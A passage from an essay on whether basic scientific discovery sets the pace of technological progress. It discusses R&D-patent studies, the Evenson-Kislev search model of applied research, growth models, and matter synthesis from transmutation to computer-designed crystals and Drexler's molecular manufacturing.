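"Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting" (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) studies a smaller but more recent change. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, divides its budget among institutes for different diseases. Reviewers score grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. One of two equally good proposals may therefore be funded and the other rejected because one institute had more money that year. The researchers used these differences in funding to estimate that an extra $10 million from the NIH leads to 2.7 additional patents by private firms. Many of these patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

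"The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D" (2023), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues, is probably the most important newer study, and its findings are less favorable to public science. When the congressional committees that control research budgets change in political make-up, some agencies gain money and others lose it. This affects the science relevant to some firms more than others. Arora and colleagues used these shifts to separate the effects of the published knowledge, trained people and inventions that public research supplies. Established firms did more research and produced more inventions when universities trained more scientists in relevant fields. They cut back when universities produced more inventions of their own, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with the established firms. They barely responded to additional published knowledge.

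This seems to conflict with the evidence from the First World War, but that evidence concerns university scientists, who build directly on one another's papers and are hurt immediately when a journal is missing. A company may lack the know-how to use a paper until it hires someone who understands it. Also, Arora and colleagues studied established firms, which do most of the research in American business but may be slow to adopt unfamiliar ideas. The effects of a discovery that led to a new industry could show up first in companies founded after it was made.

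In 2025 Azoulay and another group of colleagues asked which drugs might have been lost if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller. They identified the funded grants with the weakest scores, which would have been cut. Just over half of the conventional small-molecule drugs approved in the United States since 2000 had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. Fewer than one in ten had a patent that acknowledged NIH funding directly. The first figure doesn't show that the drugs would have been lost, because a patent can cite research that the drug did not depend on, and somebody else might have paid for the research or made the same finding later.

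Such gaps are common. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, concludes that researchers have made limited progress in working out what would have happened without a given investment. Studies that use causal methods have mostly answered narrow questions.

### From past science to future discoveries

These measurements leave little doubt that modern technology depends on past science, most of all in medicine. They are much weaker evidence on whether a missing discovery is holding back technology today, because a device that nobody can yet invent has no patent to trace and no engineers to interview. Tracing every patent of 1930 back to its scientific roots would have revealed plenty of chemistry and electromagnetism, but no hint that atomic power would require the discovery of fission.

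The counts also don't show whether discoveries are scarce. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 percent of patents connect to a paper, but that share could be the same whether inventors had used up nearly all the published science or still had decades of results to exploit.

Studies of extra funding better distinguish the two, because they measure what more science adds. Arora and colleagues find evidence that established firms are more short of scientists than of papers. But when an agency's budget grows, the extra money mostly funds more work in existing fields, and so produces more intermediate knowledge. New phenomena as important as fission or radio waves are discovered too rarely for a statistical study of a few decades to measure their effect.

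The time lags are more informative for a forecaster. Mansfield found that about seven years passed between academic research and a product based on it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected research took twenty or more. If lags like these still hold, most products of the next five years will rest on science already published. A pause in discovery would therefore do little to delay them, though it could matter a great deal over thirty years.

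## A model in which science sets the long-run pace

If scientific discovery paused, engineers could keep improving technology using existing science, but with shrinking returns. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), by the agricultural economists Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev, models this process mathematically. It treats applied research as a search through a set of candidates, and basic research as work that improves the set. In the model, science limits progress in the long run, but technology can still improve very greatly within that limit.

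### Sugarcane in Barbados

The model grew out of a history of sugarcane breeding. Growers propagate cane from cuttings, so each plant is normally a copy of its parent. For a long time nobody knew how to make cane reproduce sexually, so improvement depended on rare natural seedlings. After researchers discovered the conditions that make cane flower and set seed, breeders could grow many genetically different seedlings from random crosses, pick the best and multiply it from cuttings. Later they chose the parents to strengthen particular traits, and later still they bred for local soils and climates.

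Evenson and Kislev give figures for the breeding station in Barbados, which worked on random crosses from 1880 to 1939. Random crossing produced ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. From 1928 to 1939 it produced one more important variety and three minor ones. The station began deliberate crossing in 1929, and this produced 14 important varieties in ten years.

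| Breeding method, 1929–1939 | Seedlings tested per successful variety |
|---|---|
| Deliberate crosses, first five varieties | 1,800 |
| Deliberate crosses, next nine varieties | 2,700 |
| Random crosses | 13,000 |

Successes became rarer as breeders kept using one method, and a new method made them common again. Because both programmes ran at the same station in the same years, differences in climate or equipment can't easily explain the gap. But the numbers of varieties are small, and the station may have assigned its best breeders to the newer programme.

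None of these advances required a new fundamental law. Breeders learned to use the phenomenon of seed-setting in cane, and deliberate crossing drew on intermediate knowledge about how plants inherit traits. "Basic research" in this model means anything that gives applied researchers better candidates to test, so the model's conclusions about science cover much more than physics.

### One period of research

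Let y be the yield of the best variety in use. In each period, researchers test n new candidates, whose yields they cannot predict. If the best candidate yields more than y, growers adopt it and y rises to that candidate's yield. Otherwise they keep the old variety, so y never falls.

F(z) is the probability that one candidate yields no more than z. The probability that all n candidates yield no more than z is F(z)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one yields more than z is 1 − F(z)ⁿ. Integrating 1 − F(z)ⁿ over all z above y gives the expected gain from the period's research.

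To get a formula, Evenson and Kislev assume that yields follow an exponential distribution:

F(y) = 1 − e^(−λ(y − θ)).

Here θ is the lowest yield a candidate can have, and λ sets how quickly candidates become rarer as yield rises above θ. With λ = 1, about 37 percent of candidates beat θ by more than 1 unit, 14 percent by more than 2 and 5 percent by more than 3. The model uses θ to represent the state of basic knowledge. People who understand more about cane can skip the candidates that were bound to do badly, which raises θ. Mokyr similarly argues that a wider base of knowledge reduces wasted effort.

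The expected gain per period is then

(1/λ) × Σ (1/i)[1 − F(y)^i], summed over i from 1 to n.

Suppose that λ = 1 and y is 2.30 units above θ, so that one candidate in ten is an improvement. The average improvement is 1 unit, so a single trial gains 0.1 on average. Ten trials gain 0.81 on average, less than ten times as much, because growers can use only the best result. The formula depends on y and θ only through their difference, which is the lead of practice over basic knowledge. The larger this lead, the less each trial is expected to add.

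### If basic knowledge stands still

With θ fixed, every success makes the next one less likely. The expected gain from one trial is e^(−λ(y − θ))/λ, which keeps shrinking as y rises, while the cost of the trial stays the same. A permanent gain of one unit per period is worth 1/r today, where r is the interest rate per period. A trial that costs c is therefore worth running only while

e^(−λ(y − θ)) / (λr) > c.

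If r is 5 percent, a permanent gain of one unit is worth 20. With λ = 1 and a trial that costs half a unit, research is profitable until the lead reaches 3.69, where it stops. Evenson and Kislev conclude that technology then stagnates forever unless something else changes.

They call a technology exhausted when better varieties still exist but finding one costs more than it is worth. If the cost of a trial fell tenfold, the stopping point in the example would move from 3.69 to 5.99 and breeders would start searching again. A lower interest rate would have a similar effect. So would a more varied set of candidates, such as the collection of 15,000 rice varieties that the International Rice Research Institute assembled in the Philippines. Cheaper trials can therefore get much more out of old science, but each further tenfold cut in cost raises the stopping point by only another 2.30 units.

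### If basic knowledge advances steadily

Suppose that basic research raises θ by the same amount every period and that the number of trials stays constant. If the lead is small, the expected gain in y from applied research exceeds the rise in θ, so the lead grows. If the lead is large, the expected gain is less than the rise in θ, so the lead shrinks. The lead therefore settles around the one value at which the two are equal, and from then on y rises on average as fast as θ.

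The model's main result is that running more trials increases the steady lead but does not change how fast y rises once the lead has settled. If no trials are run, however, y stays constant and basic knowledge accumulates unused.

To see how much the size of the lead matters, suppose λ = 1 and θ rises by 0.1 per period. With one trial per period, the lead settles at 2.30, where e^(−lead) = 0.1. The table gives the leads for larger numbers of trials.

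| Trials per period | Steady lead of y over θ | Gain over one trial | Periods of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.58 | 2.28 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 9.18 | 6.88 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.09 | 13.79 | 138 |

In every row y ends up growing by 0.1 per period. Yet a breeding programme that moved from one trial to a million would end up with varieties that it would otherwise have reached 138 periods later. If a period is a year, that is more than a century of progress, with no acceleration in basic science. (These leads are the points at which expected gain and the rise in θ balance. Because real improvements come in jumps, the average lead is roughly 0.6 higher in each row, which leaves the differences between rows almost unchanged.)

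The gain would also come quickly, with nearly nine-tenths of it in the first period, because the best of a million candidates should beat θ by about 14.4. With ten trials a period, y would rise by 0.81 in the first period, about eight times the usual 0.1, and then by less each period until growth returned to its usual rate. Technology would then stay a fixed distance ahead of where it would have been, but an observer who saw only the first few periods could easily think that growth had risen for good and that the lead would keep widening.

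The doubling test for the binding constraint therefore gives different answers over different horizons. Doubling the number of trials from one to two permanently moves practice about seven periods ahead. Doubling the speed of basic research makes little difference at first, because applied researchers need time to exploit the new knowledge, but it overtakes the extra trial after roughly a dozen periods and then keeps gaining. It would take about 145 periods to overtake the programme with a million trials. Over the next thirty years, the number of trials could matter far more than the speed of science, even though science alone sets the long-run growth rate.

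In this example the nth trial adds about 1/n to the steady lead, so running a million trials is worthwhile only if the millionth costs at most about a millionth of a unit of yield per period. Evenson and Kislev calculate that when each trial costs 0.4 units, the best number of trials is three, whether θ rises by 0.1 or by 0.9. Extra researchers alone would not produce the jump if each trial still needed its own field and growing season.

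### A test on the Green Revolution

Nearly thirty years later, the two economists tested the model on the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through developing countries from the mid-1960s. International research centres bred many of these varieties and supplied breeding material to national programmes. In *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, Evenson and Kislev (2005) treated this material as equivalent to a rise in θ and called it "recharge". They examined how many varieties of wheat, rice, maize, beans and potatoes national programmes released in three periods between 1965 and 1996.

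For the five crops together, the main estimates imply that increasing the number of breeders alone by 1 percent led to about 0.45 percent more varieties. The same increase in international breeding material added about 0.38 percent, and in national material 0.14 percent. Doubling only the number of breeders would therefore produce about 37 percent more varieties, while doubling all three inputs would almost double the number of varieties. Wheat was an exception, because its returns diminished sharply even when all three inputs increased.

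This fits the model, but many other accounts of research would also predict that doubling everything works better than doubling one thing. The measure of international material counts varieties from the international centres that a country had already released, so it may partly reflect good growing conditions or an active approval board, either of which might lead a country to release many varieties of every kind. The number of breeders is partly estimated from each crop's share of scientific publications. The Barbados figures are closer to a direct test of what better candidates are worth, because they compare two methods at one station.

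### How much better the best candidate can be

The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumption that draws are exponentially distributed, because the shape of the distribution determines how large improvements are. But improvements would become rarer at the same rate with any continuous distribution. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that after a large number K of independent draws from any such distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from random variation.

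The next table compares three distributions in which the average candidate beats θ by 1 unit. In the first, the margin is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2, and it can't be larger. The second is the exponential with λ = 1. The third has a heavier tail, in which the chance of beating θ by more than x is 1/(1 + x)², so extraordinary candidates are much more common.

| Trials in one experiment | Expected best, bounded | Expected best, exponential | Expected best, heavy tail |
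|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14.4 | about 1,770 |

In the bounded case, one trial a period keeps y about 1.37 above θ when θ rises by 0.1 a period. Unlimited testing could add at most another 0.63, or about six periods of progress, compared with 138 for a million trials in the exponential case. Efficiencies are bounded in this way. No amount of testing will raise a steam engine's efficiency above Carnot's limit for its temperatures, although testing might still make engines much cheaper.

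In the heavy-tailed case, going from one trial to ten would eventually raise the steady lead from 9 to 99, a gain equal to 900 periods of ordinary progress. But most of that gain depends on very rare finds, and y would need well over a thousand periods to get close to the new level. Growth still returns to 0.1, but too slowly to matter for forecasts.

There is little data on which tail is realistic. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) cites figures on the commercial returns from new drugs that fit a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, with an exponent of about two-thirds. With an exponent that low, the theoretical average is infinite and a few blockbusters account for most of the total. The paper also notes that the shape of the extreme tail is hard to establish statistically, and the underlying data has only ten groups of drugs. Sales are also a poor measure of how good a drug is, since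 a slightly better drug can take most of a market.

Evenson and Kislev also set measurement error aside by giving each trial a single true result, so the gain of 138 periods assumes a million accurate trials. In practice, a plot of cane may yield well because of the weather or the soil, and in a large experiment the candidate that looks best has usually been lucky as well as good. If luck and real differences both follow a bell curve and vary equally, that candidate's real advantage over the average will be only about half its apparent one. Researchers can repeat the trials to check, but that takes land and time.

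### Growth without new science

If θ never rises but the number of trials grows every period, the model gives a result that challenges the view that science sets the pace. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) developed a model of this kind to explain why the number of patents in the United States had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers had risen sharply.

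The explanation begins with records. The first idea for making a product is the best so far by definition. The second has a one in two chance of being better, the third has a one in three chance of being the best yet, and so on. The expected number of improvements among I ideas is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I.

A hundred ideas give about five improvements, and ten thousand give only about ten. To keep improvements coming at a steady rate, the number of ideas has to grow by a constant percentage. If people patent only improvements, the number of patents can stay flat while the research workforce grows.

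Patents could also have stayed flat because firms were patenting a smaller share of their inventions. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, Kortum (1994) acknowledges that his previous research had pointed to this explanation, though surveys of research managers did not support it.

Productivity had meanwhile kept growing at a roughly constant percentage rate. For a steady flow of patents to produce this, each patent must improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average, however good the previous best is. Kortum proves that this happens only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea has quality above q is q^(−β). The quality of the best of K ideas is then roughly proportional to K^(1/β). Productivity therefore grows at 1/β times the growth rate of K, and it can do so indefinitely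 even if the distribution never improves.

Kortum's model is closely related to the exponential case of the sugarcane model. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm follows an exponential one, so reading y as the logarithm of productivity turns the exponential case into Kortum's. A rise of 0.01 in y then means productivity growth of about 1 percent. The two results differ mainly because the models treat research effort differently. If the number of trials in the sugarcane model grows by a small fraction g each period, y rises by about g/λ more per period than θ does. With λ = 1 and trials growing by 5 percent a period, y would rise by about 0.15 a period instead of 0.1, for as long as trials kept growing at that rate.

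The claim that basic science sets long-run growth thus depends on research effort levelling off. That assumption is reasonable over a long enough period, since the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. In Kortum's model, population growth keeps research expanding, and without it people eventually stop doing research. But research effort has risen for decades, and if machines could do more of the testing, it might keep rising after the population stopped growing.

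The effect of such an increase on productivity depends on the exponent 1/β, which econometric estimates generally put below 0.1, according to Kortum. At 0.1, multiplying the accumulated stock of research by a million would make productivity about four times higher, equal to about 70 years of growth at 2 percent a year. The estimates come from much smaller changes in research, so nobody knows whether they would hold for an increase this large.

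Jones's model produces steady growth without a heavy tail because its candidates are recipes that researchers make by combining ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow about a million. If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the productivity of the best one rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to N. Productivity then grows at a constant percentage rate if the number of ingredients does.

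In this model a discovery is extremely valuable because each new material or effect doubles the number of recipes people could try. But someone must also evaluate them. The forty-first ingredient adds about a trillion recipes, nearly all of which people would have to reject without testing. Jones recognizes that growth is limited by how many recipes researchers can evaluate, and assumes they work fast enough for the number of ingredients they have covered to grow exponentially. He supports the model with evidence that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and scientific papers have all grown, whereas Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable ideas. But these numbers could also have grown because people now publish and patent smaller advances. Teng, an economist at Yale, leaves open whether recombining old ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones or keeps growth going.

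### If discovery responds to effort

The sugarcane model assumes that θ rises by a fixed amount, whatever anyone does. This assumption makes the gain from extra effort a one-off. It is also the model's least realistic assumption, since basic research takes people and equipment too.

Suppose that effort in basic research rises a millionfold along with the number of trials. Even if the speed of discovery has an elasticity of only 0.05 with respect to effort, θ will rise twice as fast as before. With an elasticity of 0.2, it will rise nearly sixteen times as fast. Practice would make a one-off jump and then keep growing at the faster rate.

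Discoveries may also get harder to make as θ rises, just as better varieties get harder to find. Suppose that each additional unit of θ halves what a given amount of basic research achieves. Basic research would then have to double every ten periods to keep θ rising by 0.1 per period. One extra doubling would again give a one-off gain, bringing every later discovery forward by ten periods without permanently changing the growth rate. Some forecasts of rapid AI-driven progress use a growth equation with an exponent for how quickly discovery gets harder, and their results depend heavily on its value.

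Applied research can also help basic research, as better lenses helped Koch. If better devices make discovery faster, a jump in y will speed up θ. Kortum suggested letting successful research create general knowledge that improves the distribution for everyone, but left this out of his first version for simplicity. The published article includes such spillovers, and Kortum uses the patent record to infer a limit on their strength. If each discovery had made the next much easier, a growing number of researchers should have produced a growing number of patents.

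Finally, a discovery can create a new set of candidates instead of improving an old one. Evenson and Kislev give electricity, antibiotics and atomic energy as examples, and sketch an economy in which basic research opens new technologies at a steady rate. Researchers move to the new technologies, where improvements are easy, and leave the old ones as they become exhausted. In the long run, technologies become exhausted at the same rate as basic research opens new ones. The faster new technologies appear, the less researchers search each one before moving on.

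This last case is closest to the discovery of fission or radio waves. Before such a discovery, engineers have no distribution to draw from, and no number of trials in existing fields can substitute for the discovery. The formulas can't predict when the next discovery will come, because the rate at which basic research opens new fields is an input to the model.

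## Matter synthesis as a test case

"Matter synthesis" can mean turning one element into another, making matter out of energy, making a material that a computer has designed, or building an object atom by atom. These four technologies face different obstacles. Because those obstacles are fairly clear, the four make a good test of the claim that basic discoveries set the pace of progress.

### Turning lead into gold

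Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from cheaper metals, but they could not have succeeded with furnaces and acids. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Gold has 79, mercury 80 and lead 82. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei without changing the nuclei. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. Breaking a chemical bond takes a few eV, while removing a proton or neutron from a heavy nucleus takes about 8 million eV. A typical atom in a furnace at 1,500 K has about 0.2 eV of thermal energy.

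More alchemists, or cleverer ones, could not have made gold, because they didn't know about nuclear reactions. Physicists discovered these in the early twentieth century. In 1941 three physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury with fast neutrons and made radioactive gold. In 1980 Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley made a few thousand atoms of gold by knocking pieces off bismuth nuclei, and Seaborg estimated that an ounce made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

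The best-known recent case comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In May 2025 CERN announced that ALICE, one of the collider's experiments, had measured lead turning into gold. The lead nuclei travel at 99.999993 percent of the speed of light, and most of those that come close to each other pass without colliding. As they pass, each nucleus's electric field acts on the other like a very short pulse of light, which can knock out a few protons and neutrons. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold.

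Nobody observed the gold directly, because detectors at the LHC cannot identify the leftover nuclei (ALICE Collaboration, 2024, *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*). The team counted the protons and neutrons that flew forward into detectors 112.5 metres from the collision point, then used a computer model that links the loss of three protons to gold. The model predicted the rate of three-proton events within the measurement error, but its rates for one and two protons were 17 to 25 percent too low. The inference is still safe, partly because experiments at an older CERN accelerator had already shown lead changing into gold between 2002 and 2004, according to a physicist whom Gibney (2025) interviewed.

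According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, weighing 29 trillionths of a gram in total. ALICE's collision point now produces up to 89,000 gold nuclei a second. At that rate, making a gram would take about a billion years. Each nucleus hits the beam pipe or other equipment almost immediately and breaks apart.

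Better accelerators would not make this route profitable. Gold's only stable form has a total of 197 protons and neutrons, so the most common form of lead would have to lose eleven particles. Removing them separately takes about 77 million eV per atom, or more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours per gram, even in a machine that wasted no energy. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1,000, several times the price of a gram of gold.

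A better choice of starting material avoids most of this cost. "Scalable Chrysopoeia" (2025), a paper from the start-up Marathon Fusion, proposes surrounding a fusion reactor with mercury-198, which makes up about a tenth of natural mercury. A fast neutron from the reactor would knock one neutron out of the nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays into stable gold within days. The company calculates that a plant could make about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat. The scheme uses only known nuclear reactions, but nobody has a fusion power plant to try it in, and the gold would probably have to be stored for years while radioactive impurities decayed.

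Some transmutation is already economical. Reactors turn uranium into plutonium by the tonne, and makers of high-power electronics put silicon into reactors, where neutrons turn a few of its atoms into phosphorus, spread very evenly. The remaining limit on making gold is cost. Engineers would need a cheap source of suitable neutrons, and finding one is mostly a matter of know-how.

### Making matter from energy

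Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the energy equivalent of a mass. For one kilogram it is 1 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 25 terawatt-hours.

Physicists routinely turn energy into matter. A gamma ray with more than 1.02 million eV can become an electron and a positron (the electron's antimatter partner) when it passes close to a nucleus. In 1955 the Bevatron accelerator at Berkeley made antiprotons, each together with a new proton. Every known process of this kind makes matter and antimatter in equal amounts, so making a kilogram of matter also makes a kilogram of antimatter and takes at least 50 terawatt-hours of energy, roughly the electricity Portugal uses in a year.

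Existing machines use far more energy than that minimum. CERN makes antiprotons by firing protons into a block of metal, and only about one collision in a million produces a proton–antiproton pair. Each incoming proton carries about 14 times the energy of a pair, so the beam uses about 14 million times the minimum. At that rate, making a kilogram of new protons would take more than 20,000 years of the world's present electricity generation. Engineers could make the process much more efficient, since CERN did not design the equipment to make matter in bulk.

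However efficient the machine, it would make a kilogram of antimatter along with the kilogram of matter, and its owner would have to store the antimatter. If the antimatter touched ordinary matter, a kilogram of each would annihilate, releasing 50 terawatt-hours and leaving no net gain in matter.

Producing ordinary matter without also producing antimatter would require changing the total baryon number, which counts each proton or neutron as +1 and each antiproton or antineutron as −1. This total has stayed the same in every reaction anyone has observed. Physicists have monitored 50,000 tonnes of water in Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector for decades without seeing the reverse process, a proton decaying into lighter particles. This implies that protons last more than 10³⁴ years on average if they decay in the way most often proposed.

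One reason to think that baryon number can change is that the universe contains a great deal of matter and hardly any antimatter, although the early universe should have made both in nearly equal amounts. In 1967 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov listed three conditions for producing a surplus of matter from equal amounts of matter and antimatter. Some process must change baryon number, the laws of physics must treat matter and antimatter slightly differently, and the process must happen out of thermal equilibrium, because otherwise the reverse process would cancel it.

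Physicists have confirmed that matter and antimatter behave differently. In 2025 LHCb, another CERN experiment, reported that a heavy relative of the proton and its antiparticle decay in a particular way at rates that differ by about 2.5 percent. But each decay leaves baryon number unchanged. Gerard 't Hooft worked out in 1976 that current theory implies a process that changes it. This process should have been common when the universe was hotter than about 10¹⁵ K, but at ordinary temperatures it is so rare that nobody expects ever to see it. Most physicists also think that known physics cannot explain the size of the observed matter surplus.

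Fundamental science does limit technological progress in matter synthesis. A machine that makes a net surplus of matter would need a phenomenon that nobody has observed, and perhaps a law that nobody knows. Adding engineers would not help, and physicists don't know whether the missing process could run in any machine people could build.

However, this gap matters little, because ordinary matter is cheap. The reverse process would be far more valuable. If somebody could make protons and neutrons decay on demand, a kilogram of any material could release up to 25 terawatt-hours.

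### Making a material that a computer designed

Chemists have made perhaps a few hundred thousand of a vastly larger number of possible inorganic crystals. Computers can now search the rest, using approximate quantum mechanics to estimate the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms. The usual test is whether the crystal would have less energy than any mixture of other known substances containing the same atoms.

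For example, suppose that elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −1.0 eV per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. The atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form AB and pure A, with half the atoms in each and an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.55 eV per atom, it is stable by 0.05 eV per atom. At −0.45, it would release energy by separating into AB and A.

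A positive result doesn't show how to make A₃B. It doesn't even guarantee that A₃B will form, because these calculations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero, while chemists make most ceramics in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. If a crystal has two metals that could occupy the same positions, mixing them at random at 1,300 K lowers its free energy by up to about 0.08 eV for each atom involved, which can exceed the calculated stability margin.

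The route matters as well. When a chemist grinds three powders together and heats them to make a ceramic, two of them may react first to form something very stable. Little energy is then left to drive the reaction with the third, so the mixture can stay as it is indefinitely. A material can also be made without being the most stable form. At ordinary pressure diamond is slightly less stable than graphite, yet diamonds last for billions of years, and factories make them by the tonne. Chemists knew by about 1800 that diamond was pure carbon, but nobody had a reproducible way to make it until the 1950s.

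In November 2023 Google DeepMind published "Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery", which reported what was then the largest search for new crystals. Its system, GNoME, proposed crystals by altering known ones and by generating structures at random. A neural network estimated their energies, and slower quantum calculations checked the promising ones. DeepMind then added the results to the network's training data. The share of selected structures that passed the check rose from under 6 percent at the start to more than 80 percent by the end.

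GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were more stable than any mixture of previously known substances. When the new structures were also compared with mixtures of one another, 381,000 remained stable, several times the 48,000 that earlier work had identified. DeepMind compared the full 2.2 million to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures without GNoME's help, which is good evidence that the method finds real crystals, but not that it helps chemists make them.

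The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of compounds in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them very unlikely to be practical. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" before anyone has shown that it is useful. GNoME greatly increased the number of candidates, but a lack of candidates was not the main shortage chemists faced.

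The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to address the shortage of recipes. Software trained on published papers suggested starting powders and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and X-rayed the product, and if the result was poor, another program chose a new recipe. In a paper published on the same day as GNoME's, the team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Only 37 percent of the 355 recipes the lab tried worked. Of the 17 targets it could not make, 11 failed because a reaction was too slow, and each of these had a reaction step with a driving force below 0.05 eV per atom.

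Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. For about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the robots had probably made a known compound in which the metals were mixed at random. The calculations had predicted an ordered version, which should have produced extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The robots did make many compounds without human help, but the critics had the stronger case on whether those compounds were new.

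Something similar happened in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with specified properties instead of screening a list. Researchers used it to generate candidates with a stiffness of 200 GPa. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of them, a tantalum–chromium oxide, and measured 169 GPa. That was an impressive result for a designed property, but the metals in the sample were again mixed at random, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material was a compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

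A group led from MIT had a clearer success the same year. It constrained a generative model to place atoms in geometric patterns that can produce unusual magnetism. The model proposed ten million structures, and about one million passed a stability screen. The group simulated 26,000 of these in detail and made two, each a new compound of titanium and two other metals. Computers handled the earlier steps in bulk, but people had to make each compound separately in a laboratory.

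In 2025, Wenhao Sun and Nicholas David looked back on an effort to learn from published recipes, which had extracted about 32,000 of them for solid compounds. They concluded that models trained on these recipes would be of limited use for making new materials, partly because the recipes reflect what chemists have usually done. Papers also seldom report failures. The unusual recipes were more helpful, because they suggested ideas about how crystals form that the researchers could test.

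Deng and colleagues' superconductivity record also depended on the route, since no list of stable crystals would have contained their pressure quench.

For most designed materials, then, chemists lack intermediate knowledge about how solids form. Laboratories can get it by trial, as Mittasch did with catalysts, and robots make each trial cheaper. But three ingredients, with five possible sources for each, ten temperatures, five heating times and three atmospheres, give 18,750 possible recipes for one compound. At the A-Lab's rate of about 21 recipes a day, trying them all would take two and a half years.

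### Drexler's case for molecular manufacturing

The most ambitious project is to build large objects with every atom in its intended place. Eric Drexler, the engineer who advocated exploratory engineering, made the main technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). The book starts with physical principles such as thermal vibration, errors and friction, then uses them to design bearings, gears, mechanical computers and eventually whole factories. Its last part works backwards from those factories through simpler systems to things chemists might make first.

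The central idea is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds two reactive molecules and brings them together at a chosen spot, so that they bond there and nowhere else. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet. An obvious worry about Drexler's method is that heat makes everything at this scale shake. If the arm holding a molecule has stiffness k_s, its tip strays from the intended position by a typical distance

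σ = √(kT/k_s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. The chance that the tip strays a whole bond length in a given direction is roughly e^(−27), or one in a trillion. Halving the stiffness raises it to about one in a million. Heat therefore sets a requirement for stiffness, which a designer can try to meet.

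Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the simplest self-replicating machine in Drexler's book. It would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and would fit in a cube about 100 nanometres wide. It could tolerate one error in every hundred million operations. If it needed one operation per atom, it would make an average of 0.2 errors per copy of itself, so about four copies in five would be perfect. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

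### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that none of this could work. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he answered "never" to the question of how soon such robots would arrive. The behaviour of an atom during a reaction depends on all the atoms near it, so he reasoned that a machine would need a separate arm to control each one. The arms are also made of atoms, and that many arms wouldn't fit in a space one nanometre across, a problem he called "fat fingers". He also thought that an atom would stick to the arm carrying it and not come off in the right place, which he called "sticky fingers".

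*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated the idea. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. The machine would position whole molecules, and their atoms would not need to be controlled separately because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that assemble proteins) guide reactions precisely without such fingers.

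Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or anything else that water would spoil. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and mechanical arms instead of a liquid. Holding the molecules apart until the right moment, he said, would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

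Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not designed. Smalley was also wrong about water, because other chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry organic solvents. Smalley's point about the list of reactions was much stronger. Drexler had calculated that suitable reactions should exist, but in 2003 hardly anyone had tried them, and only experiments could show how many would work.

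### The 2006 assessment

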